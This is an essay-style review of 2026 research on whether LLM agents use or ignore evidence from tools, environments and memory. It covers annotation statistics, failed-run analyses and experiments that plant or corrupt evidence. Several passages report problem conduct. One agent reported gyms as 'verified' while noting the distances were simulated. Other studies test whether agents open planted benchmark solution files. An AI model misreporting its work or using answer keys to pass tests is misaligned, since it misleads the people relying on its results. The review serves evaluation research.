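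A high agreement rate and a low kappa can both be right when the experts give nearly all the labels the same mark. If two experts review 1,000 labels and each rejects 41, with four rejections in common, they agree on 926 labels. If they had each rejected 41 at random, they would have agreed on about 921, so their agreement is barely better than chance and kappa is 0.06.

Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version called PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa). It sets $p_e$ to one half whatever marks the experts gave, which reduces the formula to $2p_o - 1$ and gives 0.853 here. They are right that kappa drops sharply when one mark dominates, and a low kappa doesn't show that the labels are bad. *AgentLTL* (2026) ran into the same problem when it compared a language model's verdicts with those of a rule that checks whether an agent's answer rests on its tool results. The two agreed on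 77.6% of traces, but kappa was 0.09 because both usually gave the same negative verdict. Kappa stays closer to raw agreement when marks are more mixed. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, reports that people and a model agreed on 95.7% of grading criteria, with a kappa of 0.89.

PABAK is only the percentage agreement on a different scale, so it can't show whether the experts agreed about which labels were wrong, and they mostly didn't. One expert rejected about 56 of the 433 edges. Another rejected only one of the same edges, and the pair's agreement score suggests it was not among the 56.

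The experts agreed with Claude more often (95.7%) than with one another, but the study is wrong to take this as a sign that Claude performs within the range of human judgement. Agreement with Claude here is the share of its labels that the experts accepted. If one expert rejects 4% of the labels and a second rejects a different 4%, each agrees with Claude on 96% and they agree with each other on only 92%. Reviewers who accept nearly everything will tend to produce this pattern even if the labels they accept are poor.

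The experts also started from Claude's labels, and it is easy to accept a label that looks reasonable. More importantly for the 68%, the published agreement figures cover only the labels that Claude made, not the links it missed, and non-uptake depends on those missed links. The agreement study therefore supports the links in the graphs but does not test the accuracy of the 68% figure.

Other researchers have used stricter designs. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, three experts labelled 100 traces independently and without seeing the model's verdicts. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which grades computer-using agents step by step, reviewers recorded their own labels before they saw the first annotator's. To do the same for Corral, experts would have to draw the graphs themselves. This is slow, but 25 traces would be a useful start.

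### How well language models label agent traces

In the closest comparison so far, agreement between a model and a person was low. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to sort agents' steps into ten groups, such as planning and reasoning, and compared its labels with a person's on 56 steps. Kappa was 0.30 over all the groups, but −0.16 for evaluating results and −0.06 for reflection, the two groups closest to Corral's "judgment" label. The negative values mean that the model and the person picked out the same steps less often than chance would predict. However, the comparison had only one human annotator and fewer than ten steps in each of these two groups, and Corral used a stronger model with instructions that experts had tuned for the purpose.

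Models seem to do better when they grade something definite. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, a model made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped as required, but it was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions of meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. Judging one step at a time agreed with people less well than judging the whole trace, with kappas of 0.51 to 0.61. Diagnosing errors in a trace is harder still. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models score only 11% on TRAIL, which tests this task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude labelled 95 failed runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38. Whether an agent used a result is a question of meaning, so Corral's labels probably belong with the harder cases.

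Claude might also have judged its own traces differently from those of the other two models. Ríos-García and colleagues chose it as the labeller because it gave the best balance of quality and cost in pilot trials. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Claude gave itself the highest rates of both non-uptake and revision, but it might find more to label in text written in its own style. Repeating the labelling with another model would test this. Manglik and colleagues did such a check on their own system, which writes reports on large collections of traces, and found that two judges from different companies ranked the reports similarly, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99.

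In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave agents five experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms explained a chemical reaction. Two models graded the agents' reasoning on four skills, and any score that a model had given itself was discarded. All ten agents, including GPT-4o, scored near the maximum for updating their beliefs. This result and Corral's seem to conflict, but both could be right about GPT-4o because the agents' tasks differed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, software fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data after each experiment and showed the agent how well each one fitted, so the agent had only to name the ones that fitted best. Corral's agents had to work out for themselves what a spectrum or a precipitate meant, and models had the most trouble with this step in the artificial organisms of Gogleva and colleagues.

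Kuroki and colleagues also had two chemists grade 60 traces without seeing the models' scores. For predicting experimental outcomes, the chemists' average scores for the ten agents correlated closely with the graders' (0.86 and 0.92). For designing experiments, one chemist's averages correlated at 0.82 and the other's at 0.58, with an error range that included zero. The chemists didn't check the scores for belief updating.

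Ríos-García and colleagues do have evidence that doesn't depend on Claude's labels. The 773 traces that experts tagged by hand contain 1,465 cases of agents repeating tool calls without taking in new information, or almost two per trace. So agents fail to use results fairly often, but the size of the problem remains uncertain, as does whether it is worse in one model or kind of task than another.

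### How people respond to anomalous data

Krishnan, a Corral co-author, told Science News that human scientists, unlike the agents, revisit their ideas and change their minds as needed. The study labelled no human traces, so it can't show how large the difference is.

Psychologists have studied the human side of this. Clark Chinn and William Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, classified the ways in which scientists and science students respond to data that conflict with their theory. They found seven, and only one of them is to accept the data and change the theory. The categories depend on whether the person accepts the data, explains them and changes the theory. Applied to the red flame in the barium example, they look like this:

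| Response | Example | What Corral's graph would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Says nothing about the red flame | Evidence non-uptake |
| Rejection | "The loop was dirty" | A judgment, so the evidence counts as used |
| Exclusion | "Flame colour isn't relevant to this question" | A judgment |
| Abeyance | "Odd. I'll come back to that" | A judgment, perhaps a contradiction without repair |
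| Reinterpretation | "It is barium, with a trace of strontium colouring the flame" | A judgment that supports the hypothesis |
| Peripheral change | "It is a barium salt, but not a pure one" | Possibly an updated hypothesis |
| Theory change | "It is strontium" | Refutation-driven revision |

Corral has clear templates for the first and last rows but merges most of the others. Those middle rows include both good and bad science. Blaming an unexpected result on a dirty loop is reasonable if the loop was dirty, and holding one strange result in abeyance is often wiser than dropping a well-supported theory.

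A fair human baseline would need chemists to do the same tasks with the same simulated tools and write down their thoughts as they went. Some results would have to conflict with their current hypothesis, and someone who didn't know which traces were human would have to classify the responses. It would help to include both students and experienced chemists. The chemists might well score poorly on Corral's measure, because few people comment on every acidity reading, and a chemist who silently noted one and moved on would count as having ignored evidence. Researchers could ask both the chemists and the agents afterwards what each result had shown, to distinguish evidence they ignored from evidence they noted but didn't mention.

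### Rates per observation and per contradiction

The simplest improvement is to measure the share of results that go unused, rather than the share of traces that contain an unused result, preferably after removing file listings and other routine messages. This holds long and short traces to the same standard. Ríos-García and colleagues have published their labelled graphs, so anyone could calculate a first version without running an agent again, although any links that Claude missed would still be missing.

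Stating what a percentage is a percentage of also helps readers see how common a fault is and where it occurs. For example, Manglik and colleagues report that their system found the same fault in 94 of the 112 traces in which an agent used Python and got the answer wrong, which is 84% of that group and 37.6% of all traces.

A measure of belief revision would be the share of observations contradicting the agent's current hypothesis after which the agent revises it, runs a test to check the surprising result, or gives a sound reason to discount the observation. Shi and colleagues' repair rates are a step in this direction, but they still rely on the record to show that a contradiction occurred. An agent that overlooks a contradiction should score lower, so contradictions have to be identified from a source other than the agent's own words.

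Because Corral's ion task is simulated, researchers could compute what each candidate ion would do in each test, and so identify the results that count against the ion the agent currently favours. They would also need to know which ion that is at each step. They could ask the agent after every observation, but the question might prompt it to think harder about the evidence than it otherwise would. They would therefore need a second set of runs without the question to see whether asking had changed the results.

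## Reading failed runs for evidence the agents had and did not use

One way to collect cases of neglected evidence is to read failed runs, looking first for the mistake behind the wrong answer and then for anything in the trace that should have exposed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applies this method to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those.

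Studies of failed runs are good for showing how runs go wrong. They can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, or how much harm this does, because they leave out successful runs.

### A record for each failure

In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents share a task and send each other messages. Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions for AI assistants. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a coder and other specialists, produced 29 of these. The other 59 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager puts together a team of named experts for each question.

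A separate instance of Claude read each trace to the end and then filled in a form with 38 fields. These matter most here:

- **Origin:** the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the failure, and its kind, such as a wrong decision, an invented fact or a misread result.
- **Propagation:** the later steps that reused the mistaken belief.
- **Symptom:** the step at which the failing answer came out or the run stopped.
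- **Evidence:** whether anything before the symptom contradicted the mistake, and what the agents did with it.
- **Detection and response:** whether anyone flagged a problem, what they did about it, and whether that removed the mistaken belief.

The evidence field gave these results:

| Evidence against the mistake | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
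| An agent had it in its input and never mentioned it | 41 |
| Present, but in none of these groups (probably no agent saw it) | 1 |
| None before the failure | 27 |

The 19 acknowledged cases are the most convincing, because the agent's own words show that it noticed the problem. In one, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The 41 unmentioned cases are weaker evidence because the agent said nothing about the problem.

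In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already in the trace when the agent made its mistake, so the agent only had to consult it. In the other 36, the evidence came after the mistake, so the agent would have had to change its mind.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The plan changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

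The complete lack of successful repairs counts less against the agents than it seems to. The form traces a mistake whose consequences reached the failure, which excludes almost any mistake the agents had fully repaired. The agents did repair some mistakes in these runs. Who&When includes human labels for the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 11 runs Claude placed the origin after that step, and in most of those the human label marked a real error that the agents later fixed.

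The human labels also provide a check on Claude's reading. Claude picked the same step as the human label in 40 of the 88 runs and came within one step of it in 52. In 37 runs Claude picked an earlier step, by a median of three steps, which is reasonable because a wrong assumption can enter a plan some time before an agent acts on it. Claude did much better than chance at finding where the trouble began. In the CaptainAgent runs, which had a median of nine steps, it came within one step of the human label 66% of the time, and a step picked at random from nine would come that close a little under a third of the time. But no human checked the evidence field, which is the source of the figures 7, 19 and 41.

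Some of these agents were stopped before they could use what they had found. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Magentic-One runs were also the most likely to contain contradicting evidence (90%, against 64% for CaptainAgent). The totals include the interrupted runs without separating them, so it isn't clear how many of the 60 cases of unused evidence came from interrupted runs.

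### Wrong answers after a tool call

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied single models that answered multiple-choice questions with Python and a Wikipedia search. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The correct option accepted both 98,770 and the equivalent expression "85 choose 3", and without tools the model gave this option a probability of 99%. With Python, it correctly computed both values and confirmed that they were equal, which gave it no reason to change its answer. It still switched to the option with the number alone, because a single number seemed more direct, and again gave its choice a probability of 99%.

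To see how common such mistakes were, three experts read 240 tool-using traces that ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by what the model had done with the tool's output. The figures come from the second version of the paper:

| What happened to the output | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Qwen3.5-9B | All 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, absorbed anyway | 55.0% | 16.2% | 32.5% | 34.6% |
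| Irrelevant, read as support | 2.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% | 24.6% |
| Partial, taken at face value | 17.5% | 16.2% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Correct, but the model misjudged the answer options | 25.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% |
| Unclear | 0.0% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 10.4% |

All three models are small, open-weight and far weaker than the best current ones. The last column averages 80 traces from each model, and the three profiles are very different, so another choice of models could easily rank a different category first. The experts also agreed only moderately on the categories (kappa = 0.485).

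Zhao and colleagues give two very different figures for how confident the models were in their wrong answers. They had GPT-5 label a larger set of 5,725 wrong traces. In 98.2% of those with contradictory or irrelevant tool output, the model gave its own wrong answer a probability of at least 80%. But when the experts judged confidence by reading the 240 traces, they called 45.4% of the wrong answers highly confident, and 58% of those that followed contradictory output.

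The difference probably comes from how the researchers measured probability. They had the model name an option in a single token, with no further reasoning, at the end of a trace in which it had already argued for one. A model will nearly always repeat its answer at that point, so the 98.2% is weak evidence that it assigned that answer a high probability throughout the trace.

The study also includes questions that the models got right, so the failures can be compared with the successes. Over 84,347 tool results, Qwen3-Coder's probability for the correct answer rose by an average of 17 points. When the model started out more confident in the correct answer than it usually was after a tool call in similar cases, 15.2% of results turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% in other cases. Part of this gap is expected, because only a right answer can become wrong. When the researchers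 shuffled the changes in probability among questions of similar difficulty, the confident group still fell below 50% on the correct answer 10.2% of the time, compared with 15.3% in the real data. The models therefore did overreact to tool results when they already knew the answer, but less than the first comparison suggests.

The researchers then took confident, correct answers and added a misleading clue taken from an earlier failure. On average over the three models, the clue changed 50% of the answers when the prompt attributed it to a tool, 19% when the prompt also warned that tools can be wrong, and 69% when the prompt presented it as something the model might have overlooked. These rates probably overstate the effect of misleading clues in general, because the clues came from cases where a model had already gone wrong. The comparison between wordings is fairer, and it suggests that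 a model's response depends heavily on how the evidence is introduced.

### What a sample of failures leaves out

Successful runs can also contain counter-evidence that the agent ignored, so failed runs alone don't show how strongly ignoring it is linked to failure. The agent in the barium example might ignore a red flame that came from a dirty loop and still reach the right answer. Suppose that agents complete 1,000 runs, of which 100 fail, and that they ignore counter-evidence in 60 of the failed runs and 300 of the successful ones. Then 60 of the 360 runs with ignored counter-evidence fail, or 17%, compared with 40 of the other 640, or 6%.

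A researcher who reads only the 100 failures can't calculate either rate, and the 60% is compatible with very different ones:

| Successful runs with ignored counter-evidence | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 900 | 17% | 6% |
| 540 of 900 | 10% | 10% |
| 720 of 900 | 8% | 18% |

In the second row, agents that ignore counter-evidence fail as often as agents that don't. In the third, they fail less often, which could happen if most of the counter-evidence were misleading.

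Selection also distorts the Villanova finding that agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of 68 runs. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects its mistake is more likely to succeed, and the sample excludes successful runs. If using such evidence helps at all, the true rate must be higher than 7 in 68, but we can't tell from these data how much higher.

A feature that stands out in traces may also have little to do with the outcome. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) includes traces of both successful and failed runs on scientific tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08, yet a language-model judge rated 84% of Claude's runs and 89% of GPT-5.4's as successes, a difference that could be due to chance. Statistical models that used the number of errors, revisions and tool calls predicted success no better than always guessing the more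 common outcome. Someone who read only Claude's failed runs would still have found many errors to blame. Bansal and Balaji counted tool failures and phrases such as "let me correct", however, not ignored evidence.

Adding successful runs would give the two failure rates, but a gap between them still wouldn't prove that ignoring evidence causes failure, because hard tasks may produce both more contradictory results and more wrong answers. A fairer comparison would use many runs of the same task. Zhao and colleagues are well placed to begin, since GPT-5 also labelled 7,665 traces that ended in the right answer, but they give the breakdown only for traces that ended in the wrong answer.

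### Knowing how the run ended

Someone reading a failed run knows that the answer was wrong, which the agent didn't, and this can affect how they judge its use of evidence. Suppose an agent trying to identify an ion gets nine results that fit barium and one red flame, and answers barium. A reader who knows that the ion was strontium will wonder how the agent missed the flame. If the ion was barium, a reader who knows this may blame the flame on a dirty wire loop. The agent's behavior and evidence are the same in both cases, but only the first reader is likely to record a failure to use the evidence.

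This kind of hindsight could have affected the labels in the Villanova study, because Claude had read the whole run before it labelled anything and the form asked it to find a mistake. It could also have affected the experts in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, who could see the correct answer. Neither study measured how much hindsight affected the labels.

Hindsight probably matters least in the 19 runs where an agent acknowledged the problem in writing. It matters more in the 41 runs where the annotator had to judge that the agent should have noticed a result it never mentioned. To test this, researchers could cut each trace off just after the relevant result, mix in successful runs, and ask a second annotator what the result suggests. If that annotator often sees nothing remarkable in it, the agent's failure to mention it is easier to excuse.

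### Successful and failed runs together

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) included successful runs in *ACED* and measured how often agents found good evidence and how often they then answered correctly. They built simulated worlds in which they knew every cause and effect. In one part, ACED-Query, an agent collects data, changes variables to see what happens, and answers a question such as which treatment helps without harming a protected group.

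Claude labelled a turn as strong evidence if it had computed the right quantity, the result was adequate, and the result supported the correct answer. In one task, the agent had to find a way to detect disorders earlier without adding false alarms. Its early turns didn't count, because it hadn't yet compared the options on both outcomes. The turn that counted showed that an expanded test panel raised early detection from 65% to 89% with almost no change in false alarms. Claude knew the correct answer, so hindsight could still affect its labels, but the need for a specific calculation leaves less room for it. (A human who labelled 48 turns independently agreed with Claude on 85%.)

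For each run $i$, let $S_i = 1$ if any turn contains strong evidence, and $C_i = 1$ if the final answer is correct. The three measures are

$$\text{acquisition} = P(S_i = 1)$$

$$\text{retention} = P(C_i = 1 \mid S_i = 1)$$

$$\text{ignored evidence} = P(S_i = 1 \mid C_i = 0)$$

When agents had no limit on turns, they answered correctly in 91% of the runs that reached strong evidence (the retention rate), yet 35% of the failed runs had also reached it. These figures are compatible. Suppose 800 of 1,000 runs reach strong evidence and 72 of those (9%) end in a wrong answer. If 134 of the other 200 runs also fail, the 72 make up 35% of the 206 failures. Someone who reads only the failures would conclude that agents often waste good evidence, although they usually answer correctly when they have it.

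Retention can overstate how often agents use evidence, because an agent can ignore its evidence and still guess correctly. Without any data, models answered 38% to 58% of the main ACED-Query questions correctly. If agents guess correctly half the time when they ignore strong evidence, a 9% error rate would mean they ignored it in about 18% of runs.

The other part, ACED-Repair, doesn't need an annotator to find the evidence. An agent has 15 experiments to work out why a simulated production system is failing and to recommend a fix. Chen and colleagues could simulate every setting an agent tried, so they knew whether it had tried one that worked. Across 12 models, agents tried a working setting in only 20% of runs, and in those runs they recommended a working fix 95% of the time. Most failures here came from not finding the decisive evidence. But recommending a setting that has just worked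 takes little interpretation, and only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account of the cause. Agents working with the artificial organisms of Gogleva and colleagues could likewise find a cure without the right diagnosis.

### Giving agents their full history

In ACED-Repair, an agent normally sees only its latest result and the notes it wrote on the previous turn. It can run code on the stored data, but otherwise a result that it didn't write down is gone. To find out how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues ran five models again on the same 54 problems with the full conversation history:

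| Model | Fix worked: notes only → full history | Fix worked and explanation was right: notes only → full history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% → 65% | 41% → 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% → 52% | 17% → 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% → 52% | 43% → 43% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% → 26% | 11% → 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% → 33% | 4% → 19% |

Results from a single set of runs are noisy. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 43% and then 22% on the stricter measure under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra's gains from the full history look more reliable, since it scored 56% with the history and between 39% and 48% in three sets of runs with only notes. Claude Opus 5.5 also found more working fixes with the history than in any of its three sets without it, but its explanations of them hardly improved.

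Some of these two models' failures, and probably some of Qwen's, came from losing earlier results. A reader of the original traces could easily have blamed the agents for ignoring those results. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison only on ACED-Repair, so we can't tell from it how many of the ACED-Query failures had the same cause.

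## Planting or corrupting evidence in an agent's environment

A researcher who plants evidence in an agent's environment knows in advance what it is and where it will appear, and can run the same task without it for comparison. Someone who reads recorded traces has to decide afterwards which results the agent should have used. Some researchers plant helpful evidence and check whether the agent uses it. Others replace a true result with a false one and check whether the agent recovers.

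### Solutions left in plain view

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions into the environments of three benchmarks. They added a file called solution.sh to the agent's working directory in Terminal-Bench, which consists of jobs on a Linux command line, and in SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of reported bugs in real software. In AppWorld, the agent runs errands such as sending messages through simulated apps, and reads a help page to learn which commands it has. There they added a command that, according to the help page, "returns the complete solution to this task".

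The solution counts as discovered if it appears in the output of a command that the agent ran, even if only as a file name in a listing. It counts as used if the agent then opens it, runs it or calls it. The researchers ran each task $n = 10$ times. If the agent used the solution in $c$ of those attempts,

$$\text{interaction@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

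The fraction is the chance that the agent used the solution in none of $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one use, and the formula then averages over tasks. For discovery@k, $c$ is the number of attempts in which the solution appeared.

Suppose that in ten attempts at one task, the agent saw the solution in eight and opened it in three. Discovery@1 is 80% and interaction@1 is 30%. The fraction of three-attempt groups in which the agent never opened the solution is $\binom{7}{3}/\binom{10}{3} = 35/120$, or 29%, so interaction@3 is 71%. Discovery@3 is 100%, because the agent missed the solution in only two attempts, so any group of three includes one where it saw the solution.

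These are the results for single attempts, with the share of runs that discovered the solution followed by the share that used it:

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% → 37% | 98% → 17% | 98% → 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% → 50% | 53% → 6% | 100% → 0.3% |
| Command A, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80% → 50% | 94% → 15% | 91% → 6% |

The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench. The rate rose by only one to three points on the other two benchmarks, where the model seldom used the solutions.

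Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. This holds for every model on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but only for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, where the other two models used the solution in about 63% of the runs that discovered it. Behaviour also varied between attempts. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, so it could use the solution on most tasks but often didn't.

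The researchers judged whether an agent had used the solution by searching its commands for the solution's name. This misses an agent that prints every file in the directory without naming any, and it wrongly counts an agent that deletes the file or writes its own file of the same name. Such errors could shift the Terminal-Bench figures somewhat, but they can't explain the gap in AppWorld, where the agent has to type the command's name to run it.

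### Cheating, traps and inattention

An agent might avoid using a planted solution because it suspects a trap or because using it looks like cheating. Many developers would want an agent to behave that way, so the low rates of use are a problem only if the agents had neither reason.

Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to review the agent's reasoning for the three turns after each discovery, in runs where the agent never used the solution. They found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. In at most 4.9% of these runs, the agent said it preferred its own approach. In most of the rest, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. This was true of 97% of gpt-oss-120b's unused discoveries on SWE-Bench. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps, then looked up the phone commands.

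On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without planning to act on it in 45% of these runs, so the paper's discussion goes too far in saying that the reasoning in such runs does not mention the solution at all. The grader also had no category for cheating, so it would probably have put an agent that treated the solution as off limits under "prefers own approach". A model that has learned to leave answer keys alone might also do so without writing anything about it.

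For Terminal-Bench, two other details make inattention a better explanation than reluctance to cheat. The prompt told the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task, so its instructions included opening the solution. The researchers also tried renaming the file README.md, which doesn't look like an answer key. If the agent had been avoiding cheating, the new name should have changed how often it opened the file, but gpt-oss-120b opened README.md in 37.5% of runs and solution.sh in 37.1%.

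The AppWorld result is harder to interpret because the agents may be avoiding the extra command rather than overlooking it. Their instructions are to complete errands through the apps, the help page states that the command gives away the answer, and nothing in the prompt suggests that they may use it. Telling some agents that any available help is allowed would be a simple way to separate the two explanations. The researchers came closest to this on Terminal-Bench, where they told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the solution file. It did so in 95% of runs and solved 82% of the tasks. This confirms that the model could use the solution, but an explicit order overcomes both inattention and reluctance. The researchers also tried a milder prompt, asking the agent when it first saw the file whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised use from 37% to 53%.

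Leaving the planted solution unopened is also a different kind of failure from the isopropyl ester case in the Corral study. It shows that agents can pass over useful information they weren't looking for. It isn't entrenchment, because the planted file doesn't contradict anything the agent believes.

### What changed how often agents used the solution

With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often on two of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it used 18% of the solutions it discovered at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On SWE-Bench, the share of all runs that used the solution rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, that share stayed close to zero at every setting.

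A dedicated file-editing tool had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, it reduced gpt-oss-120b's use of the planted solution from 17% to 11% in one scaffold and from 16% to 8% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with only a command line has to look around to work, while an agent with an editor goes straight to editing. The editor also made agents better at fixing bugs when there was no planted solution. The paper's claim is that the set-ups where agents use planted solutions most also do best on the ordinary benchmarks, and this therefore holds for its prompts but not for its tools.

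The prompt that told the agent to investigate every file worked best. It raised use on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%, and success on the unmodified tasks from 40% to 44.5%. Telling the agent only to explore raised use to 29%, and adding "be curious" raised it to 30%.

The effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular kind of task, is less clear. Command A used the AppWorld solution at least once in ten attempts on 27% of tasks after training on AppWorld's own tasks, and on 42% after training on a broader set of terminal tasks. Each figure averages three training runs, and every broadly trained model used the solution on more tasks than any narrowly trained one. Narrow training may reduce use partly because the model gets better at the task and needs less help. But on SWE-Bench, training on similar bug-fixing tasks increased use from 15% to 21% of runs. Three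 methods of training the model to take more notice of its surroundings, such as removing files mid-run and putting them back, all failed to increase use.

### One false result in a run that had succeeded

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the reverse experiment. The researchers started with successful runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. In each run, they corrupted one tool output that the answer had depended on, then let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

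The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged. Recovery depended mostly on the model, with rates of 94% to 98% for GPT-4.1 and 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B. In 54.8% of judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in 32.7% it reached the right answer and acknowledged the problem. Counting only acknowledged corrections would therefore greatly understate how often the agents recovered.

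This is a serious problem for measures like Corral's, which count a revision only if the agent writes down a new hypothesis to replace the old one. An agent that drops a mistaken idea without saying so gets the same label as one that keeps it. Corral's tasks are quite different from looking things up in Wikipedia, so these proportions can't be used to correct its 26% figure for refutation-driven revision, but they suggest that Corral could have missed many revisions.

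A silent recovery doesn't always mean that the agent revised a belief, because it may never have believed the false output or may have known the answer all along. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 65.8 on HotpotQA with a working search tool and still scored 52.7 when the tool returned no evidence. These are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale up to 100. To show that an agent revised a belief, a researcher would need a sign that it had first accepted the false result, such as a search for the wrong person that it later abandoned.

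How agents respond also depends on the kind of corruption. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed evidence that was fluent and wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar difference in 1,920 runs with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Each faulty run contained one fault. When a tool returned an error message, the agent's text treated the result as a problem 91% of the time. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%, the agent's text did so 59% of the time. Agents also reported problems in 27% of cases where nothing was wrong, so the 59% includes some false alarms. *Tools Fail* (2024) had already examined excessive trust in tools, using a calculator that gave wrong answers without any warning.

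Kraishan measured recovery separately, by comparing the final state of the environment with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Agents that had written about the problem recovered in 55.6% of runs, and agents that hadn't recovered in 55.7%. These rates are nearly equal partly because they combine faults that differ in how easy they are to notice and repair. Within each type of fault, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, but the advantage became uncertain once Kraishan also accounted for the model. An agent can also count as recovered and still report a false number to its user, because the measure covers only the final state of the environment.

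Three of Kraishan's models were reasoning models, which produce extended thinking before they act. Compared with ordinary models from the same families, they wrote about problems 9 points less often but changed their next action 10 points more often. Kraishan takes this to mean that they notice less and act more. But the paper acknowledges that an agent that notices a fault without mentioning it is counted as not noticing, so some of the difference could come from agents that noticed a fault and changed their next action without writing about it.

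### When the false results keep coming

A single false result does limited damage if the agent can look again. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, by varying what its search tool returned on HotpotQA:

| What the search tool returned | F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct pages | 44.8 |
| A misleading result early on, then correct pages | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
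| Wrong but related pages every time | 9.5 |
| Shuffled, off-target text every time | 4.7 |

With persistently bad evidence, the agent did much worse than it would have from memory. GPT-4o fell even further, from 52.7 without evidence to 2.8 with shuffled text. On arithmetic problems, a broken calculator similarly reduced Qwen's accuracy to 14%, from 52% without a calculator.

The obvious explanation is that agents trust their tools over what they already know, but the results on FEVER suggest a second possibility. In FEVER, the agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't provide enough information. Random guessing among these three labels would be right a third of the time, but the agents with shuffled evidence scored 11% and 3%, so they must have been choosing the wrong label systematically or failing to answer. An agent that sees only irrelevant pages and answers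 "not enough information" gets no credit if the claim is true, although its answer fairly describes what it was shown. Some of the lost points may therefore come from agents sensibly taking the evidence at face value.

Still, it is puzzling that agents readily follow bad search results when they often pass over a file that contains the solution. One difference is that they asked for the search results but came across the file by chance. Engländer and colleagues suspect that training explains the behavior. In the successful runs that models learn from, tools mostly return what the agent was looking for, so the model learns to seek particular information and act on it, and gets little practice noticing anything else. This would explain both findings, but the studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would give the same agent the same information, once as a search result and once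 as a file it happened to find.

### Records and summaries of earlier runs

Some agents store what happened in past tasks and add the relevant parts to the prompt for a new task. They may store raw records, which show a successful run step by step, or condensed summaries, which state general lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered both kinds of memory in four such systems, with 13 models and nine benchmarks, and checked whether the agents' success rates changed.

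The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled the steps, or substituted records from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the summaries, corrupted some of the words, or replaced the lessons with irrelevant remarks ("Art expresses human creativity and emotion") or strings of symbols.

Damaging the raw records often lowered success rates sharply. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when it received irrelevant records instead of curated ones. GPT-5.2's fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps of its own recorded runs. But Qwen3-235B still succeeded 77.6% of the time when its summaries consisted of meaningless symbols.

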